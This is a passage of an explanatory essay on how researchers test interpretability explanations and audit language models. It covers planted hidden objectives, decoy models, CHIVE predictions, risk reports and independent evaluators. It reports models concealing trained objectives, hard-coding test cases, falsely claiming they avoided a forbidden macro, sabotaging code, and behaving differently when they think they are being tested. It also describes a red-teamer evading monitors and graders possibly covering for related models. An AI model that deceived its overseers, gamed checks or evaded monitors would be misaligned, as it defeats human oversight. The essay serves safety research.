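The percentages for language models are harder to assess because they depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says that the result changes with how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to French cities and weakly to cheese and cycling. An auditor could reasonably say that its main job is France, but the label "French cities" would still fail a recall test that included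 weak activations. So even if 90% of neurons have one main job, fewer than 90% may have an accurate label.

The method may also find common themes too easily, because a capable model that searches long enough for a link between cats and cars will often find one, whether or not the network uses it. A direct control would mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and ask the same auditor what they have in common. If the auditor often found one main job for these mixed sets, the 90% would reflect the auditor more than the network. The percentage alone doesn't show how this control would turn out. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a companion paper with more detail on the larger models.

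The 90% and 70% also can't be compared directly with the 2023 result, so the contrast is less dramatic than it seems. OpenAI's 2023 project counted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this and the 90% don't measure the same thing. They also come from different subject models. The 70% is for the same model as the 1.7%, but it counts neurons with one main meaning, whereas the 2023 project scored labels on how well they predicted activations.

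Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about completeness, because even neurons with clear meanings could combine in ways nobody has examined. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because naming what a neuron responds to is only a small part of explaining what a network does with it.

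Supporters were much more enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it "may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI was not neutral, since it had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, says Cammarata may well be wrong. The claim is worth testing, and the image-model results make it more plausible, but for language models it has not yet passed a test that would distinguish one broad concept from several related ones.

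### What to demand from an agent

An agent should hand over its complete log, including the raw output of each experiment, because agents misread measurements and their summaries repeat the errors. Haklay and colleagues' study used about 14 tool calls per component, few enough that a person could recheck a random sample of components in full. Monitors can help choose further logs to read, but a log that a monitor has cleared may still contain a hack.

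The log should include the hypotheses that failed. Haklay and colleagues' agent considered three to five hypotheses per round over 4.5 rounds per component, or around 18 in total for each, though some were probably repeats. If each false hypothesis had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one of 18 would pass about 60% of the time. A reader who sees only the hypothesis that passed can't account for this. As with circuits, the final hypothesis therefore needs one more test on new prompts.

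Reruns show how much of the conclusion depends on chance. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score on SAEScientist-Bench had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three runs, so a single run could have made it look either respectable or poor. Researchers should report all the runs, not just the best. Agreement between runs is limited evidence, because the same model may remember the same paper or make the same guess each time. It helps to compare the full investigation with two baselines that take little compute: the agent's answer before it runs any experiments, and a model's one-pass answer from a fixed set of results. If the full investigation does no better than these, the experiments have not been shown to add anything.

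Finally, researchers should test the agent on targets whose answers nobody has published. These could be circuits that a team has analysed but kept private, or models with planted behaviour for auditing agents to find. The experts' answers need checking too, as the supposed previous-token head showed. Researchers also have to keep the targets private afterwards, since a published answer can end up in the next agent's training data.

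## Trying the method on models whose answer is known

Experts' descriptions of a circuit can be wrong, and an agent may have memorised them. Researchers can avoid both problems by building the answer into a model and checking whether an explainer finds it. They call a model built for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

### From written functions to hidden objectives

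The simplest targets are functions rather than trained networks. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, consists of functions, some with noise or exceptions, whose correct descriptions are known. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function. A hypothetical example is a function that returns a high number for every French city except Nice. An agent that tried only Lyon and Marseille would miss the exception, and the grader would catch the error by comparing the agent's description with the correct one. FIND tests how well an agent experiments, but its functions have no learned internals to explain.

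Tracr, a compiler from the same year, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every component does. The tiny model in Miller and colleagues' study of circuit tests was compiled this way. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed only because of that. InterpBench (2024) instead trains networks so that chosen components carry the variables of a given program. Mueller and colleagues used a network of this kind with a known IOI circuit.

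With larger models, researchers usually know what they planted but not where in the model it ended up. In one popular design, they train a model to give clues to a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 published models of this type. Their NLA described a single activation, from the token that opens the model's reply. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the description and guessed three words, and the NLA passed if one of them was right. The secret word is fairly easy to spot in such models, because a concept that is active but absent from the conversation is probably the secret.

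The most realistic test models have a hidden tendency or objective that affects many of their answers. The best-known example comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic.

### The chocolate in the recipes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model learned the objective in two stages. It was first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional paper from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are the models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. The other five are useful because a model that acts on them must have learned them from the documents.

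An auditor who notices that the model put chocolate in an omelette has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model does such things because it believes reward models favour them.

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. SAEs were among the techniques the teams used, but the contest can't show how much they contributed, because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search without them. Four teams are also too few to average out differences in skill.

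Replacing the people with an AI agent solves this problem, because researchers can run the same agent many times with different tools. The essential comparison is then

$$\text{uplift}=S(\text{investigator with explanations})-S(\text{investigator without them})$$

where $S$ is the success rate or another score. If an agent finds a planted objective in 12 of 20 runs with an NLA and in 11 of 20 without it, the NLA has probably contributed little, however convincing its descriptions were in the 12 successful runs.

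Earlier agents had succeeded on this model with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The first SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. That would be of little use to an auditor who doesn't have the right text to train on.

### What the NLA added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original study. The investigator could always exchange messages with the target. Depending on the run, it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the target's training data. The team trained the NLA and the SAE on ordinary text that contained none of the invented documents.

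| Training data the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some runs found the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No improvement | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA over the answer. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other oddities. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the oddities themselves.

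The agents in the last row of the table did well using search alone. They did better than agents that could search everything, because those agents assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

This is the best evidence so far that an NLA can help an investigator find something important. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained the Oxford story, and it might have brought up reward models regardless of the activation it was given. Feeding it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which is some evidence against that possibility, although they did often mention particular biases. Where the knowledge came from may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what is wrong with the target, but it matters a great deal to anyone who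 wants to use the explanation as a reading of one activation.

The grading may also have helped the NLA somewhat. The researchers thought the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. The change seems reasonable, but an agent that can only talk to the target has no such evidence. The researchers tuned the rubric until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports, then left it unchanged for all the runs.

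### Fifty-six models instead of one

A method's success on one target model is weak evidence of how it will do on the next, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations on AI safety. They planted each one by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models.

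The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten predictions after each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another language model write many document openings for the target to continue as raw text, outside the chat format, and it read no activations.

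Tools that use the target's internals did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate hardly changed. On models given the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. One tool, which steers the target towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

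In one case, SAE features about regulation and criticism of government helped the agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two of the tools that don't read activations each led to 15 successes on the same model. The team had also developed its tools on this model and 11 others, so the SAE may help less on a new model.

A tool can also produce accurate explanations that don't help a particular investigator. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better with the same explanations.

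### Explanations of behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours are convenient, but auditors mostly want explanations of behaviour that arose by itself. To test such explanations without knowing the full cause, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Several of them had also worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

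Their program, CHIVE, collects the test cases in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge decides whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

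For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, since the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

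Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Removing the filters didn't change the conclusion.

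A predictor model estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the conversation transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an NLA, an SAE with labelled features, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

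| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and a night of automatic prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't help either. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B.

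The 0.814 also shows why the transcript-only row is so important. Anyone who read the conversation could have achieved nearly all of the NLA's 0.808, but someone who saw only that score could easily have concluded that the NLA's explanations were good at predicting behaviour.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

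The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found the cause stated explicitly for only three. Vaguer clues occurred for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001.

In one example, a plausible reading of the NLA's explanations led to a wrong prediction. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would not change which channel Gemma looked up. Without the explanations, the predictor had leaned slightly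 towards the right answer because "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model's access to its own internals helps it predict itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same results from such experiments on Qwen3-8B. Qwen then predicted its own behaviour on new claims no better than Llama predicted Qwen's. The result was the same when they swapped the models' roles. Training improved the predictions, but apparently by teaching general facts about how the target model behaves. An earlier study with the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question remains open.

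The negative result has limits. The predictors could only read activations, because editing the prompt would have given away the answer and intervening on the activations would have nearly done so. The test therefore did not cover circuits or steering. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Finally, most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas auditors care more about behaviours like concealment, which may have clearer internal signs.

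Developers already use these tools in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't say what someone reading only the transcript would have concluded. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. For instance, the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and the tools didn't help with that kind of prediction.

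### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

NLAs helped with the planted objective but not with the natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting leaves something unusual in the activations. If the concept of reward-model bias is active while a model writes an omelette recipe, an investigator knows what to investigate. Natural behaviour usually comes from something in the prompt, such as the name of a parameter, so an investigator who finds that name in an explanation learns nothing new. The two tests also involved different questions, so planting may not explain the whole difference.

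In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly by planting the same behaviours in different ways. The three behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods to plant each behaviour in small open models, and adjusted the training so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. Any difference in how easily the tools found a behaviour should then come mainly from the training method.

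The training method made a large difference to how hard the models were to read. The most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a separate stage at the end, often produced the hardest models. Training a fresh model from a different family on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour also made the task harder. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour being identified 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The researchers think the usual training text has an odd style that leaves a mark on the model, and that a model trained on another model's ordinary answers doesn't inherit this mark.

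So the objection is largely right about the usual recipes. A high score on one planted model may reflect the recipe more than the tool. The ranking of the recipes changed from one behaviour to another. Mixing in unrelated training data is a common way to make planted behaviour more realistic, but it sometimes made the behaviour easier to find. These models had only about a billion parameters, and nobody knows which recipe best imitates a fault that arises naturally in a large model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several recipes, including second-hand models, and reporting how strongly each model shows the behaviour.

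### Leaks, lucky guesses and decoys

Target models also become less useful as tests once their answers are published. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a suitable investigator for the reward-model audit because it didn't know the study, but later models may have read about the fictional Oxford paper during training. Developers can also fit their tools to a public test set, even without meaning to, by keeping whichever settings find the known answers.

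The remedy is to make new targets and keep them private, which has become fairly cheap. Sheshadri and colleagues released their system for making models, so an evaluator can plant a fifteenth behaviour that nobody has seen. CHIVE can produce between 1,700 and 2,000 new investigations of natural behaviour for about $3,300 in model fees, not counting the cost of running the target. Private targets can still be predictable if the method for making them is public. If every target learned its behaviour from invented documents, a tool could do well by detecting traces of those documents. Evaluators therefore have to vary the training method as well as the behaviour.

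An investigator agent may find the right answer by guessing, especially if it can submit ten predictions. Comparing the agent's results with and without the explanations controls for much of this, because it can guess in both cases.

Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar check to four showcase examples from the NLA paper. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's explanations led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. Karvonen's team described only the odd behaviour to two older Claude models that couldn't have read the paper. In all four cases, each model named the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the researchers needed the NLA to think of the cause, though it may have helped them decide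 which guess to pursue.

Like HackBench, most of these benchmarks can't measure false alarms, because every target has something wrong with it. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that one of its auditing agents had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a normal model.

Including decoys, which are models with nothing planted in them, shows whether an auditor raises false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two decoys among five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither decoy. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy version of the task. Two decoys are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all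 benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

A good decoy should go through the same kind of training as the real targets, but on harmless material. Otherwise an auditor could pass just by noticing that somebody had altered the model. In some runs, researchers can also shuffle the explanations, as they do with feature labels, by giving the auditor explanations of activations from an unrelated conversation.

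## Combining the checks and deciding what to rely on

Suppose an explainer has labelled 10,000 features of a new model, and an auditor has to decide which labels colleagues may use. No single check is enough. It makes sense for the auditor to start with the checks that take the least work, drop each label as soon as it fails, and save the most demanding checks for the few labels that matter most.

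### An order of work

Before scoring anything, the auditor should write down what each label will be used for. The label "mentions of French cities" might be used only to help people search for features, or it might be used to support the claim that the model uses this feature to name a country.

| Stage | Applied to | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score, with inactive passages that resemble the active ones | Every label | Labels that don't fit the feature's activity | Whether the scorer used the label |
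| Shuffled labels, rules that ignore the label, an untrained network | A sample | A broken test, or a pattern that any network would show | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Intervention | Labels that claim an effect | Features with no effect or a different one | Effects on prompts outside the test |
| Independent evaluator with new text and a different task | Labels that people will rely on | Luck, and habits of the first scorer | Mistakes that both evaluators make |
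| Known-answer trial | The whole procedure | A procedure that misses planted faults or finds faults in decoys | Whether natural faults are as easy to find |

Detection scores for all 10,000 labels would cost about $59 at EleutherAI's prices. It makes sense to run the controls on a few hundred labels first, because the controls test the score rather than the labels.

The known-answer trial estimates how often the procedure passes good explanations and how often it passes bad ones. It doesn't judge individual labels either. An organisation can reuse both rates for later batches if the subject model and explainer stay similar.

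The explainer may try again after a label fails, but the auditor should score the new draft on new passages.

### Why the second check has to make different mistakes

Suppose 30% of explanations are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 270 good and 140 bad ones pass, so 66% of those that pass are good. A second check with the same pass rates and independent errors leaves 243 good and 28 bad ones, which raises the share to 90%. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 410 explanations, and the share stays at 66%.

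Let $G$ and $B$ stand for good and bad explanations, and 1 and 2 for passing each check. The odds that an explanation is good after passing both are

$$\frac{P(G)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(1\mid G)}{P(1\mid B)}\times\frac{P(2\mid G,1)}{P(2\mid B,1)}$$

The last factor, which measures what the second check adds, is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if the two checks' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Most real pairs of checks probably fall in between. For example, if the second check passes 90% of the good explanations that passed the first, but also 60% of the bad ones, the factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the share of good explanations rises only to 74%.

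The starting share of good explanations matters just as much. If only 10% are good, the share among those that pass is 33% after one check and 69% after two independent checks. A starting share this low is realistic for free-text explanations, since Lek and colleagues found support in the text for fewer than a quarter of the claims from released NLAs.

Each check also rejects some good explanations. If each rejects 10% of them, requiring explanations to pass two independent checks rejects 19%. That loss is acceptable when choosing labels for a public database, but less so when looking for signs of danger, where the rejected explanation may be the important one.

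An auditor can measure how often two checks make the same mistakes by running both on explanations known to be false. If 140 pass the first check and about 28 of those pass the second, the errors look independent, provided the second check also passes about 20% of all the false explanations. The false explanations should include near misses such as "European cities".

Besides sharing mistakes, models from one developer might cover for each other when one grades another. Anthropic considered this possibility in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Claude models had graded much of the evidence. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't use the graders' scores, and found few important problems that the graders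 had missed. Such selection is essential because reading only what a grader flagged can't reveal what it missed. Coverage was uneven, though, and researchers read only a handful of transcripts for one sabotage test.

### What a second method added in Anthropic's audits

The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release provides an example of corroboration. The model had replied in unexpected languages, which led researchers to faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations in which it switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's explanations mentioned the right language well before each switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Random mentions of foreign languages would not have produced this pattern.

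In the Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian before the user's mention of vodka, which had seemed an obvious cue. The model also still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers came to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they searched the training data and found such examples.

Without that search, the team would have had only a plausible story that the model assumes its users are foreigners. A developer who acted on that story might have trained the model to answer in the language of the prompt, which would have hidden the symptom and left the faulty examples in place. Karvonen and colleagues' check put in doubt whether the team needed the NLA, but the search makes that question less important because the faulty examples exist either way. The search can't show that these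 examples caused the switching, but retraining the model without them would test that.

The other finding concerns an arithmetic problem that a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

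The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own earlier one.

Without the graph, an auditor could have reported either a lying model or a harmless habit, depending on whether they quoted the explanations that mention deception. The graph supports the account of where the number came from, but it gives much less evidence about why the model didn't mention the tool. The conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive therefore still rests mainly on the NLA. A stronger test of where the number came from would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether the model then reports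 492.

The evidence is thinner for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. During training, it had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable falsely indicating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model never wrote anything like that. Anyone can see the false statement in the transcript, but the evidence for the motive depends on the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with the experiment on odd and even numbers, which used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting. The result makes hidden reasoning about graders more believable in general, but doesn't confirm that it happened in this transcript.

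### Paying someone to find a counterexample

Besides scoring an explanation, the independent evaluator could search for texts that refute it. An organisation could pay the evaluator, whether a person or an AI system, for each such text. For example, an evaluator who suspects that the French-city feature actually responds to spelling would submit a sentence about Baton Rouge. A program would run the subject model on the sentence, and the evaluator would earn the fee if the feature became active. Payment would depend on the activation, so nobody would have to judge who argued better.

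Errors on ordinary text should count more against an explanation than errors on strange strings that never occur in practice. Strange inputs still matter if someone might attack the system. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that adversaries could exploit the fragility of the simplified networks that researchers substitute for a model to interpret it.

A review that finds no errors is informative only if the reviewer would have noticed them. An organisation can measure how often a reviewer catches errors by including some explanations it knows are false. Suppose 10% of the explanations under review are bad and the reviewer never rejects a good one. If the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones, about 2% of the accepted explanations are bad. If the reviewer catches only 20%, about 8% are bad, which is only slightly better than the 10% without review.

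Claims about beliefs and motives are harder to check because no activation directly shows whether they are true. One proposal is debate, where two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing one expert argue for one answer did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without one of the study's additional conditions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

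The case for debate also depends on what it is compared with. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a tougher baseline, in which people could freely consult a model that was usually right. The oversight methods it tested had no overall advantage over this baseline. Its researchers knew of no public test in which such a method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model.

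For explanations, the right baseline to compare debate with depends on why the explainer might be wrong. If it may be trying to mislead, as the models in Lermen and colleagues' experiment did, the adviser who defends wrong answers is a fair comparison. If it is honest but makes mistakes, questioning it may work as well as a debate. The experiments didn't test explanations of activations, and it's possible that neither debater would know the answer in that case. Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which debate was the most successful oversight method for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen model became stronger.

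The best evidence for adversarial review comes from a related problem, monitoring AI models for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview describes how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the company's monitors. The current version of one monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour but almost none of the attacks that used METR's best strategy, so a developer's own test cases can evidently make a check look much stronger than it is. The exercise also found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

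Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal messages, confidential documents and code. In 24 minutes, it judged the section broadly honest and raised three criticisms, including that one passage was too reassuring because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed several times. Mythos 5 was also one of the models under assessment, so its approval carries little weight, but its criticisms are useful because people can verify them.

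### Keeping the tests separate from training

A check also needs protection from the people and programs it tests. The explainer's developers should learn whether a batch passed, but not see the test items or individual results. Someone with no stake in the results should keep the test items. The check should be replaced once its answers become public or the developers have changed the explainer in response to its results. An old check can still be useful during development.

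Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview describes a similar separation for whole models. If an audit or monitor reveals a fault, developers build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to try remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a source separate from both. Developers don't train on the audits and monitors or repeatedly adjust remedies to satisfy them. Anthropic acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly, because developers act on them.

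Anthropic also bars training against monitors that read activations or the model's written reasoning. It reports two exceptions for Mythos Preview: filters on some of the training data had access to earlier models' reasoning, and a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Both exceptions involved written reasoning rather than activations, but a similar error could expose the output of an NLA or a probe to reward code. To enforce a ban, a developer therefore needs an automatic record of every program that reads activations during training.

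Before anyone sees a result, researchers should record the exact claim, the source of the test items, the type of intervention, the passing score and the result that would refute the claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, objected that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous hidden goals. Without such a limit, a company can explain away almost any finding.

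The record should also name the second method. Agreement between the attribution graph and the NLA is weaker evidence than it seems if the auditor would have responded to a disagreement by trying a probe, and then steering.

### How much evidence each use needs

An explanation used only to suggest a hypothesis can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, provided that someone tests the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's public announcement, agents auditing the model with the hidden objective, without access to training data, found the root cause in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. That improvement helps a team that can run many investigations and check the results.

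Debugging requires more evidence, because someone will change the model based on the explanation. At least one method that doesn't rely on the same text should support the explanation, and the repair should work as predicted. If faulty translations caused the Russian replies, removing those translations should stop the replies without special language training. The explanation doesn't need to cover everything the model does.

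Supporting a claim that a model is safe is the most demanding use, because the evidence is often that investigators found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an investigation would find it 15% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4.3%. Ten independent investigations would find the objective about 80% of the time, but ten runs of the same agent with the same NLA are far from independent.

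Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6. In its February report on the model, Anthropic considered it likely, but not certain, that the researchers would have noticed misaligned goals active in a wide range of situations. It didn't expect them to have caught misalignment that appears only in situations they didn't study.

In a later exercise, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, although audits had succeeded in the three previous exercises. Two other checks helped because they covered different evidence. Monitoring of the model's actions detected the bugs, and the tools that monitor training flagged the data used to create the model.

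Developers present such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines, quoting another source, as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that the models have no severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. One is the alignment assessment, and the others concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the models' own training.

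In its review of the earlier report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not have hidden misaligned goals from the assessment, partly because models can recognise artificial tests. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Regulation so far seems to focus more on access and rigour than on what makes an explanation acceptable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for rigorous evaluations that limit the risk of deception by the model. Under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations where appropriate. None of the provisions Apollo describes sets a passing score for an explanation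 or requires a second method.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as internal ones, and would benefit from that access. Its best argument is an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages reduced it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment.

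Outside reviewers have often had less access than that. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the August report itself. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. To check explanations of internals, evaluators need the activations and permission to run different tools on them, besides financial independence, because an evaluator who can only read the developer's NLA output will inherit its errors.
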